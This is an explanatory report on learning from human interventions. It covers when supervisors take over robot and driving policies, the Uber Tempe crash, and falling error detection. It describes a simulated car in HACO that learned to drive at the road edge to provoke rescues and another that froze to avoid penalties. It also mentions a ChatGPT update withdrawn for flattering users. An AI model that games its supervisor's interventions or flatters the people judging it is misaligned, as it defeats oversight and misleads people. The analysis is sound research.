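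EIL produced the fastest car, but every one of its runs ended early. Zhu, Meger and Dudek attribute this to EIL's assumption that the supervisor takes over promptly, which makes its estimates too optimistic. They had already adapted EIL to count a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover, so the bad steps in the drifting example would no longer have counted as good. The remaining problem may be errors that began more than 30 steps before a takeover, or errors for which the supervisor never took over.

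EIL did not fail on every task. At a roundabout, 30% of EIL's runs ended early, compared with 36% for HG-DAgger and 24% for LfDI. At an intersection, the rates were 44% for EIL, 45% for HG-DAgger and 40% for LfDI. LfDI's advantage was much smaller on these tasks than on the highway, where the researchers had collected over 2,200 interventions, more than on any other task.

LfDI had information that HG-DAgger lacked, including extra runs without a supervisor, in which the software labeled every early ending 4. Without those runs, LfDI's rate on the highway rises to 0.50, still far below 0.85. Having a learned cost is not enough by itself, because costs learned from noise alone gave 0.84. The comparisons based on takeovers seem to account for much of the improvement. But the highway experiment had no supervisor who was always prompt, so it cannot show how many of HG-DAgger's failures came from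 delay.

The precision of the labels made a large difference. As training went on, the researchers raised the threshold they suggested to the supervisor, to imitate growing trust. In the test with imprecise labels, the software used this threshold instead of the supervisor's own answer, and the share of runs that ended early rose from 0.34 to 0.58. LfDI therefore depends on people judging fairly well how late they reacted. The researchers assume people can do this in hindsight but did not test it. A supervisor who never noticed an error could not report reacting late to it.

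The more cautious policy was also slightly slower than HG-DAgger's. Spreading blame over many steps is risky, because an agent that learns to avoid every penalised action may not move at all.

### Why waiting helped a robot with a drawer

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, seem to have found that later takeovers are better, contrary to what the evidence so far suggests. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp an object lying in an unfamiliar position. The researchers had an expert take over at one of six fixed steps and finish the task, then trained copies of the same policy on equal numbers of expert actions. The trained policy succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78 per cent when the expert had waited until step 80.

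Waiting helped because the expert did not spend effort on things the policy could already do. Suppose the task takes 130 steps, 80 to open the drawer and 50 to grasp and move the object, and the budget is 1,300 expert actions. An expert who takes over at the start completes 10 attempts and supplies 500 actions for grasping and moving the object, while one who takes over at step 80 completes 26 attempts and supplies 1,300. If the policy can open the drawer but not grasp the object, the second data set is much more useful.

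Zhao and colleagues measure this with the "target-aligned supervision ratio", the share of expert actions that fall in the part of the task affected by the change and stay close to a successful reference run. In the example, the ratio would be about 38 per cent for an immediate takeover and up to 100 per cent for a takeover at step 80. They compared four ways of collecting data in each of 15 combinations of task and robot model, and a higher ratio correlated with higher success in 14 of them. Each correlation is weak evidence on its own because it is based on only four methods, but the pattern is consistent.

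Waiting too long also reduced success here. The researchers tested a rule that called the expert only after a failure, as a stand-in for human supervisors. On what appears to be the same drawer task, this rule produced 35 per cent success, compared with 42 per cent from demonstrating the whole task. It did worse than whole demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations. An expert who takes over after a failure has to use actions to undo the damage, and may not demonstrate the approach that the policy most needed to learn.

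These simulations probably make waiting look safer than it is. Software replaced the human expert, and the researchers assumed it could complete the task from wherever it took over. They also kept only successful recordings. When a person supervises a real robot, the object may have fallen off the table by step 80.

In one test, a real robot had to pick up a cable, pass it between its grippers and plug it in. Human takeovers worked better than whole demonstrations. The policy's weakness was plugging in the cable at a new position, so whole demonstrations used much of the budget on the earlier stages. TimelyDAgger did best, but the researchers report selected sequences of 30 trials and could have chosen favourable ones.

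In TimelyDAgger, the robot requests help, rather than relying on a person to decide when to step in. It does so when the difference between its policy's internal signals and those recorded during successful demonstrations exceeds a threshold. Software then adjusts the threshold based on what the expert does first. It lowers the threshold if the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, because the request came too late. It raises the threshold if the policy would have made the same movements as the expert, because the request came too early.

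### Handing back late

A supervisor can also hand back control too late. In *AutoIntervene*, Jinhe Tang and Weiming Zhi argue that the extra steps of human control dilute the correction. If a recovery takes six seconds and the supervisor returns control three seconds late, a third of the new data comes from after the recovery.

One study compared manual switching between a robot's policy and a human operator with automatic switching by software. The software stores camera images from successful runs and the movements that followed them. It calls the operator when the policy's planned movements repeatedly fail to match what worked in similar scenes, and returns control to the policy once they match again. After two rounds of training on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot, policies trained with automatic switching succeeded in 80.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 68.6 per cent for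 manual switching. Operators had controlled the robot for an average of 122.9 seconds per task with automatic switching and 179.9 seconds with manual switching.

The software also changed the time of the takeover, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of late hand-backs. The results for individual tasks only partly fit the dilution argument. When the robot packed a towel into a box, automatic switching used more operator time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) but gave the better policy (84 per cent success against 60). Manual switching did slightly better on two other tasks, folding a towel and moving a wooden potato.

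### When a takeover is most useful

The humanoid and drawer results seem to conflict partly because the studies measure time from different points. Zhu, Meger and Dudek measure delay by how much error has built up, so a low delay means a takeover soon after the policy starts to go wrong. Zhao and colleagues count from the start of the task, when the policy may still have 80 good steps left. Both results favour a takeover close to the point where the policy becomes unreliable.

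When a supervisor should take over depends on what the policy still lacks. If the policy cannot keep its lane, it needs a correction when it begins to drift. If it can keep its lane but cannot merge into traffic, more examples of lane-keeping add little, and the supervisor should wait for the merge. In a simulated driving test, Spencer and colleagues found that an intermediate level of intervention worked best. Intervening too readily kept the policy out of situations it could have learned from, while intervening too rarely gave it too little to learn from.

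People may be fairly good at stepping in during the right part of a task, even if their timing within it is imprecise. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes people taking over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a precise insertion, and handing back control once it is through. The training method therefore gives extra weight to these stretches. But when timing varies by a second or more, as in Zhang and colleagues' videos, a correction can start before or after the critical movement.

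Researchers can study the timing of takeovers separately from the supervisor's judgement by not letting the supervisor choose when to take over. *FailPoint-X* (2026) describes a procedure that picks 10 random moments from a set range within each failed run, restores the simulated robot to each one, and has an operator finish the task from there. But the operator repeats unsuccessful attempts until one succeeds, so the accepted recordings exclude cases where the takeover came too late to help.

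The best moment to take over also changes during training. Once a policy has learned to stay in its lane, its remaining errors may be smaller or appear later in the task. If supervisors grow more trusting at the same time, as Zhu, Meger and Dudek assume, they will react more slowly as errors become harder to see. Whether people behave this way is uncertain, because participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment often corrected the more competent robot earlier.

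## A driving agent that learned to make its supervisor take over

A policy's behaviour affects when its supervisor takes over, so if takeovers raise the score that training maximises, the policy may learn to cause them. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, describe a simulated car that seems to have done this. Their training method, HACO, produced a car that drove fairly well. When they removed HACO's penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight at the edge of the road. When they made the penalty the same for every takeover, it stayed at its starting point.

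### Learning to drive without a reward

In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the car has to get past moving traffic, traffic cones and warning triangles to reach its destination. The policy driving the car receives its speed, heading and distance from the edges of the road, directions to the destination, and 240 measured distances to nearby vehicles. A person watches with hands on a steering wheel, takes over by pressing a paddle beside it, and then drives with the wheel and pedals. During training, the policy gets no reward for arriving or penalty for hitting anything.

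It therefore has to learn from the interventions and from what the person lets pass. Li and colleagues train it to maximise three quantities together:

Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)

Q is a "proxy value", a critic that stands in for the missing reward. While the person is driving, the software still computes the action the policy would have taken in the same situation. Training raises Q for the person's action and lowers it for the policy's. As with other critics, training also carries values back to earlier steps, with a discount factor of 0.99.

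The entropy H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are. Rewarding variety makes the car explore wherever the person lets it drive. Without that exploration, the car would seldom reach the highly rated situations, and their value would spread slowly to earlier steps.

Q_int is the expected penalty from future takeovers, where each takeover is penalized only at its first step. Training subtracts Q_int, which pushes the policy toward actions that lead to fewer takeovers or smaller penalties.

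Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The policy then reached its destination in 83 per cent of runs on unfamiliar roads with nobody supervising, compared with 98 per cent for a human driver. A standard reinforcement learning method with a hand-written reward needed a million steps to reach 82 per cent. It caused about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

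### Why a rescue raises the score

During training, what happens to the car depends on both the policy and the human supervisor. If the car drifts to the edge of the road and the person steers it back, the record shows a car at the edge that was soon safely in its lane. Li and colleagues therefore say that Q describes the policy and the supervisor together. A situation from which the person reliably rescues the car can look as good as one the policy can handle, even if the policy would crash on its own.

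HACO's formulas suggest another reason why the agent assigns high value to being rescued. The agent gets no reward for arriving, so the high values in Q come almost entirely from actions that people took during interventions. If people intervene mostly at the edge of the road, the high values are concentrated there, and training can spread them to the actions that brought the car to the edge.

Q only approximates what the car and person achieve together, because the rule that carries values back uses the policy's choice of next action. But during an intervention, the person steers the car into the situation where the policy makes that choice.

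A safety guarantee in the paper also applies only to the two drivers together. Li and colleagues prove that the expected number of failures during training, with later failures discounted by γ, is at most

[ε + κ + γε²K′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

Here ε limits how often the person's own actions are unsafe, κ limits how often the person lets an unsafe action pass, and K′ is the size of the range of actions the person tolerates. A car that keeps heading for the edge would satisfy this bound if its supervisor always rescued it in time.

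The last term also seems to contain a mistake, because the final formula has ε² where the preceding line of the proof has ε. With γ = 0.99, ε = κ = 0.001, and K′ = 1, the printed formula allows 0.21 failures and the corrected one allows 10.1.

### Removing or simplifying the penalty

Li and colleagues tested three changes to the method, each with a person supervising. The return in the table is a test score for progress, speed and arrival. HACO never received this score in training.

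| Version | Test return | Safety violations per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HACO | 349 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fewer, longer interventions | 220 | 0.87 | 0.397 |
| No penalty for takeovers | 85 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Penalty of 1 for every takeover | 23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Without the penalty, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. Li and colleagues explain that this made the person take over constantly, which raised the proxy value. In tests, where nobody took over, the car left the road.

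The paper reports that with a penalty of 1 for every takeover, the car did not move at all in tests. But its return of 23 suggests that it moved a little, since the test score rewards progress and speed. This policy had the fewest safety violations of the four, so anyone judging by safety alone would have picked it even though it hardly drove.

Li and colleagues suggest that badly timed takeovers caused the freezing. A takeover can bring a flat penalty when the car is already steering back from a drift. If this happens often, the policy cannot learn which driving leads to penalties, and the surest way to avoid them is not to drive. They call this only a possibility and did not test it by varying the timing.

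The size of the penalty may also matter. HACO's usual penalty is close to zero when the policy and the person are doing nearly the same thing, so replacing it with 1 increases the penalty for many takeovers. A smaller flat penalty might have kept the car moving, but Li and colleagues did not report testing one.

The researchers trained full HACO three times but ran each ablation, a test that removes or changes one part of the method, only once. One person took part in each experiment. Full HACO's success rate had a standard deviation of only 0.04, so a drop from 0.83 to zero is unlikely to be ordinary variation. But reinforcement learning sometimes fails for unrelated reasons, and a single run cannot rule this out.

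### How large a penalty should be

Suppose a car reaches its destination 50 per cent of the time when it drives normally, and 90 per cent of the time when it provokes a takeover, because the person then drives part of the way. If arriving is worth 1 and each takeover carries a penalty of 0.2, provoking a takeover is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for driving normally. Any penalty above 0.4 removes the incentive, because provoking a takeover is then worth less than 0.5.

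Now suppose the person also takes over by mistake an average of 1.5 times per trip, regardless of how the car drives, and hands back control without affecting the outcome. Assume nobody takes over when the car is parked.

| What the car does | No mistaken takeovers, penalty 0.2 | No mistaken takeovers, penalty 0.5 | 1.5 mistaken takeovers, penalty 0.2 | 1.5 mistaken takeovers, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
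| Drives normally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Provokes a rescue | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this many mistaken takeovers, no flat penalty works. The penalty has to be above 0.4 to stop the agent from provoking takeovers, but above about 0.33 it makes driving normally worth less than staying parked.

A real supervisor would probably take over from a parked car eventually, so the example makes parking look too attractive. Methods such as RLIF penalise only takeovers, so a robot that does nothing gets the best possible total reward unless its supervisor takes over when it sits idle.

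### Making the penalty depend on the disagreement

HACO avoids both failures by comparing what the policy was about to do, a_n, with what the person did, a_h, at the first step of the takeover. The cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions:

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The penalty for a takeover is one minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the person's, so it is 0 if the actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose an action consists of steering and acceleration, with positive steering to the left. The car is near the right-hand edge, and the person takes over with (0.8, 0.6). If the policy was already steering back with (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.96 and the penalty is only 0.04. If it was still heading for the edge with (−0.8, 0.6), the cosine is −0.28 and the penalty is 1.28. A flat penalty would be 1 in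 both cases.

In the example with 1.5 mistaken takeovers, suppose the penalty is now 0.05 for each mistaken takeover and still 0.5 for a provoked one. Driving normally is then worth 0.425, provoking a rescue 0.325 and staying parked 0, so driving normally is best again.

The graded cost protects the policy against badly timed takeovers, but not against bad steering. If the policy is right to steer left and the person wrongly steers right, the policy gets a high cost for the better action. The cost also doesn't depend on how strong the actions are. If the policy brakes lightly and the person brakes hard, the cost is zero because both actions point in the same direction, even though braking too lightly may be why the person took over.

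HACO's policy also learned to be cautious from its supervisors. People usually intervened by slowing the car, and Li and colleagues say that the trained car tended to drive slowly and give way often at junctions. A penalty for disagreeing with the person does not discourage this habit.

### Whether a second study confirms the result

Two years later, *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reported the same two failures. It reused HACO's objectives and graded cost, and added a penalty for driving that disturbs the traffic behind. It also used the MetaDrive simulator, with one supervisor who had seven years of driving experience. The full method succeeded in 85 per cent of tests.

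Their ablation results are almost the same as those of Li and colleagues. With fewer, longer interventions, both papers report a success rate of 0.397, with returns of 219 and 220. Without the penalty for takeovers, the returns are 82 and 85, and with a flat penalty they are 25 and 23. Agreement this close would be surprising if the results came from single runs with different people supervising.

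For constrained policy optimization, one of the comparison methods, the safety violations, return and success rate also match the earlier paper's to the last digit, including the standard deviations. So do the results for another method in the CARLA simulator. Huang and colleagues appear to have taken both rows from that paper. They give no value for disturbance to traffic in either row, or in the three ablations that match HACO's, although it was their study's main new measure.

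They also report that the car trained with a flat penalty never moved in tests, but give it a success rate of 0.02. Success means reaching the destination, so the two statements cannot both be right.

Huang and colleagues may have rerun the ablations, since their returns differ slightly from HACO's, but their study is too close to the original in method and results to count as an independent replication. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) comes from the same group and builds on the same approach, so it isn't an independent check either. It drops the assumption of an expert supervisor, because even experts get tired or distracted. Its software compares the person's action with one from a traffic model and uses whichever has the higher estimated value.

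### Rescues that make a robot's mistakes look good

On physical robots, a rescue can inflate the critic's estimates even when the robot gets no reward for the takeover itself. In HIL-SERL, the robot is rewarded when the task succeeds, whether the policy or the supervisor is in control. Suppose the robot tilts a peg, and the supervisor takes over 10 steps later and needs another 40 steps to insert it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 received 50 steps after the mistake gives the mistake a value of about 0.61. If the policy could have recovered alone only one time in ten, that value should be about 0.06.

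The critic can correct this estimate once it has records of the policy failing alone with a tilted peg. It has few such records early in training, and a supervisor who always finishes the task prevents new ones. This is probably why Luo and colleagues warn against long, infrequent interventions that complete the task. They add that the inflated values can make training unstable.

Luo and colleagues report that, in their experience, the policy improves faster when the supervisor makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. For example, if the supervisor only straightens a peg, the policy still has to insert it, so the reward depends on what the policy can do. They recommend intervening often at first and less often as the policy improves.

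They give no measurements to support this advice. HACO's success rate of 0.397 with fewer, longer interventions is consistent with it, but HACO has no reward for success, so the cause must be at least partly different. One possible cause is that HACO penalizes the policy only for the first step of a takeover, so the penalty is no larger for a long rescue than for a brief correction. The supervisors also changed the number and length of their interventions together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

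In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct inflated values on a real robot arm. Their method, PACT, first looks for the robot's mistakes in attempts that succeeded after a takeover. A model trained on demonstrations estimates the task's progress from the camera images and arm position. If estimated progress drops before the takeover, the software marks the steps from the drop until progress recovers, or until the takeover if it doesn't.

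PACT then compares the critic's values for the person's action and the policy's action at the takeover. If the policy's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets for the marked steps, subtracting less from earlier ones. For example, if the policy's action has a value of 0.7 and the person's has 0.5, the target for the last marked step falls by the full 0.2.

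Over five tasks, the average success rate was 82.5 per cent with PACT and 58.0 per cent with HIL-SERL. People controlled the robot for 32.3 per cent of steps with PACT and 47.1 per cent with HIL-SERL. The difference in success rate was largest for the hardest task, an assembly, where PACT succeeded in 62.5 per cent of attempts and HIL-SERL in 10 per cent.

This is the closest evidence from physical robots that credit for rescues slows learning, but it does not show that the robot sought rescues. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the person's action and away from its own rejected one, so the overall improvement cannot be due only to the corrected values.

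PACT's correction changes nothing if a rescue inflates the values of both actions but still leaves the person's action rated higher. It also assumes that the person's action was better, which was often untrue of the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues measured. When the policy's action is better, a correct critic would rate it higher, and PACT would treat that rating as an error.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *ReF-HIL* that a later rescue can raise the value the critic assigns to the robot's earlier mistakes. Their software trains the critic to rate up to 10 robot actions before each intervention below a reference action learned from successful human steering. Supervisors can also mark a situation as unrecoverable, and the critic then learns to value it as one from which the robot never succeeds. The separate critics in Q-OIL address a related fault.

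A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up no report of a physical robot that had learned to provoke or avoid takeovers. Researchers might not notice if one had. Studies often track how much of the time a person is in control. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), for example, reports the share of human-controlled steps over the last five attempts. A high share could mean that the policy provokes rescues or just that it performs badly. If the share falls, the policy may have improved or become so conservative that it no longer attempts the task, or the supervisor may have become more tolerant. Success rates without a supervisor help separate these explanations.

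### What it means to exploit a supervisor

Li and colleagues write that an agent may learn to "deliberately abuse human intervention", but their experiment does not show that the agent acted deliberately. If Q is higher near the edge of the road, a policy trained to maximise Q will drive there, whatever the reason Q is higher. In training, the person's steering is part of the car's environment, like a kerb that pushes the wheels back onto the road. Software trained on human approval can likewise learn to please the person judging it without any plan to deceive them.

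The car's inputs also make it unlikely that the policy planned to get its supervisor to take over. They describe the car, the road and the traffic but not the person, so the policy could not tell whether anyone was at the steering wheel. In tests, it drove towards the edge even when nobody was there to take over. This looks like a habit that raised the score during training, and isn't evidence that the policy had a model of its supervisor.

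Even the weaker claim, that takeovers attracted the car to the edge, needs more evidence. For the version without the penalty, Li and colleagues report only how the car performed in tests, not how often the person took over during training or how high the proxy value was at the edge. The penalty also helped teach the policy which actions were bad, so a car trained without it may not have learned to steer.

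An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having the supervisor stop rescuing the car at the left-hand edge but continue at the right-hand one. If the car has learned to trigger rescues, it should turn right more and more often as training continues, whereas a car that cannot steer should show no such trend.

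## The Tempe crash and the effect of long supervision

Someone has to watch a policy for as long as it learns from interventions. Robot-learning papers often mention fatigue but seldom measure it. Zhang and colleagues list it among the reasons why takeovers are inconsistent. Li and colleagues warn that frequent requests for help can exhaust experts and make their feedback wrong or late. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) names fatigue as one limit on a supervisor's attention. None of the three papers compares the start of a session with the end.

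Li and colleagues kept each experiment to about an hour and had participants rest for at least three hours afterwards. This probably made the corrections better, but it also means we can learn little from the experiment about tired supervisors. Zhang and colleagues' training runs on real robots were also short, and success rates passed 90 per cent within 35 to 60 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues' video test could have measured fatigue. If the supervisors worked through the videos in long sittings, their later marks might be less consistent than their earlier ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people missed fewer necessary corrections as the session went on, so practice seems to have mattered more than tiredness.

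A much more detailed record of a supervisor who stopped watching comes from a public road.

### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around a fixed 11.2-mile route. A supervisor sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from the car's sensor records and footage from a camera facing the supervisor.

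| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
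| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only after consistently classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with her.

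Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The software gave no warning during that second. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The design relied on the supervisor to step in.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet away, and the investigators calculate that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped it in time. The 1.9-second limit looks cautious, because at 44 mph, with the braking that police found the car could achieve on that road, it would have needed about 70 feet to stop. That leaves roughly 2.6 seconds to start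 braking.

### What the supervisor was doing

The supervisor's phone was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58. The car spent 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34 per cent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at that point.

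The NTSB found no evidence that the supervisor was fatigued, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not gradually fade over a long drive. But she had supervised the car on this route 73 times since finishing her training, covering more than 800 miles.

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, usually because it seldom fails. This explanation is plausible, but the recordings show where she looked, not why. She may have trusted the car, or been bored and expected nobody to check on her.

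The company rarely checked whether supervisors obeyed its ban on phones. Its cars had cameras facing the supervisor, but managers usually looked at the video only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 supervisors who had broken the ban. Nine received more training and nine lost their jobs. With so few checks, the real number of violators could be much higher.

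An earlier event on the same trip suggests that she could still respond to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was about to stop driving, and she took control three seconds later. If it had alerted her 5.6 seconds before impact, an equally quick response would have left time to stop. But the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a three-second response.

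### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. The company told investigators that this let it put more test cars on the road.

The NTSB found that removing the second person from the car made the driver's job harder, because recording an event meant looking away from the road. It also left no one else who might see a hazard or remind the driver to watch the road. A second person would probably have made it harder for the driver to watch television for 39 minutes, although the NTSB could not test this.

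Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results may be too optimistic. However, a closed-course test by a British research organisation also found that the standard car avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

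### Tiredness and trust

Supervisors can miss more errors over time for two reasons. The first is the vigilance decrement: people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they keep watch. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, although the task had not changed.

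The second reason is complacency, which depends on how reliable the machine has been and can be present from the start of a shift. NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites a 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman for the finding that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails, so making a machine more reliable can make its supervisor less effective.

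Rest helps with the first problem but probably does little for the second. Someone who comes back from a break still remembers that the robot did nothing wrong in the previous hour. The breaks that Li and colleagues gave their participants therefore protect mainly against tiredness. In their experiment, participants spent a smaller share of the time driving as training went on, so they had the least to do at the end of the hour.

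Tiredness and complacency are hard to tell apart in ordinary training because the supervisor gets tired while the policy gets better. A researcher could separate them by having some people supervise a good policy and then a poor one, and having others supervise them in the reverse order. Both groups should miss a larger share of errors late in the session if tiredness is the main problem, but a larger share of the good policy's errors, whether it comes first or second, if the main problem is complacency.

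Wang and colleagues varied the robot's competence, but their experiment cannot show whether people watch a competent robot less closely, because the rates of missed corrections appear to be swapped.

### When errors and detection both fall

There is no evidence that the supervisor's lapse in Tempe affected any training, so the crash does not show what effect such a lapse would have. Uber's supervisors did contribute to the software's development by recording events. After a takeover, they could press an icon to mark the event as critical or as merely odd behaviour by the software, and they could also record unusual events without taking over. If the pedestrian had crossed safely while the supervisor was looking at her phone, probably nobody would have recorded that the software kept misclassifying the pedestrian. Uber's engineers changed how the software tracked people only after the crash.

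A robot that learns from takeovers has the same difficulty with every error its supervisor misses. In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 1,000 attempts in each of three rounds of training, with at most one error per attempt. As the errors become rarer, the supervisor catches a smaller share of them.

| Round | Errors | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
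| Middle | 50 | 70% | 35 | 15 |
| Late | 10 | 40% | 4 | 6 |

If e is the error rate and d is the share of errors the supervisor catches, the rate of caught errors is ed and the rate of missed errors is e(1 − d). The robot in the example improves enough that the number of missed errors falls. But the share of errors the supervisor misses rises from 10 per cent in the early round to 60 per cent in the late one.

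Missed errors can also become more common while the robot improves. If the robot's error rate falls from 5 to 4 per cent and the share of errors the supervisor catches falls from 90 to 70 per cent, missed errors rise from 5 to 12 per 1,000 attempts.

For a method that copies corrections, such as HG-DAgger, the main problem is delay. Collecting 100 corrections takes about 560 attempts at the early rates and 25,000 at the late ones. The late figure would be about 11,000 if the supervisor still caught 90 per cent of errors. More than half of the extra attempts are therefore due to the supervisor's lapses, and the rest to the robot's improvement.

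Methods that treat the absence of a takeover as approval can learn the wrong behaviour. Spencer and colleagues' method labels behaviour as good unless a takeover soon follows. If all ten late errors are the same mistake, the method labels it good six times and bad four times. Under RLIF, the average penalty for the mistake falls from about 0.9 to 0.4, because a missed error brings no penalty.

Mistaken takeovers also matter more in the late round. Suppose the supervisor wrongly takes over in one out of every 200 good attempts. The early round then has 4 mistaken takeovers and 180 justified ones. The late round has about 5 mistaken takeovers and only 4 justified ones, so more than half of the penalties fall on attempts in which the robot was doing well.

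The share of errors a supervisor catches can fall even if the supervisor stays equally attentive. Suppose a robot makes 100 obvious errors, of which the supervisor catches 95 per cent, and 10 subtle ones, of which the supervisor catches 20 per cent. The supervisor then catches about 88 per cent of all errors. If training leaves only five obvious errors but all 10 subtle ones, that share falls to about 45 per cent. A second camera view might fix this, but rest or a warning about complacency would not.

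Counting takeovers makes the robot look better than it is. In the example, caught errors fall by a factor of 45 between the early and late rounds, while actual errors fall by a factor of 20. Tests without a supervisor, which Li and colleagues ran after each training iteration, avoid this problem.

Researchers could also directly measure the share of errors the supervisor catches by making the robot commit harmless errors on purpose. If the supervisor catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the share is about 40 per cent, and four real errors caught would suggest about ten in total. That total would be a rough estimate because it rests on so few real errors, and it would be too low if the planted errors were easier to notice. Planted errors might also help the supervisor stay alert by making errors less rare.

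### Keeping the supervisor ready

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a manager. Uber also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift and required a break after two hours. Before the crash, it had allowed up to ten hours of driving and required a break after 4.5 hours.

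The shorter shifts address tiredness, while the second person and the chime can help when the driver's attention lapses for other reasons. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the camera began to address the weaknesses in Uber's oversight, but it gave no figures on whether people noticed more hazards afterwards. A camera may not detect when a driver is facing the road but thinking about something else.

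A robot can also ask for help, so that nobody has to watch it all the time. Muraleedharan and Anamika tested a rule under which the robot asks for a correction only when progress stops or reverses, waits after each request, and never exceeds a fixed number of requests. A simulated arm learned to pick up a cube in every test, with about half as many requests as a version that asked at every step. Asking at random worked equally well with slightly fewer requests, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of the task.

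They also suggest that steady requests avoid bursts that could tire people. Their experiment doesn't test this, because even the version that always asked needed only about 1.3 requests per success, and the supervisor appears to have been software.

Asking for help also works only if the robot can detect that something is wrong. The car in Tempe could have alerted its supervisor more than five seconds before impact, but for most of that time its software predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's path.

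## A simulated gripper and a chatbot trained on human approval

Supervisors can also train a policy without taking control, by judging what it did. This suits tasks that people can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a one-legged robot do a backflip. Late takeovers and clumsy steering no longer matter, but the policy depends on whether the supervisor can tell a good result from a bad one.

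In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind described a simulated robot hand that had learned from human judgements to look as if it was holding an object. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, trained partly on users' ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

### Learning from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each. People picked the clip that showed better behaviour, or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that assigns a reward to every step, so that the total rewards for the clips predicted people's choices. They used reinforcement learning to train the policy to increase this predicted reward, and people compared new clips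 as the policy changed.

The software uses the two totals to calculate the probability that the supervisor will prefer the first clip, with the same formula that LfDI uses to compare stretches of driving. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for the first clip gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 comparisons were enough to teach the backflip. They took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy practised for about 70 simulated hours.

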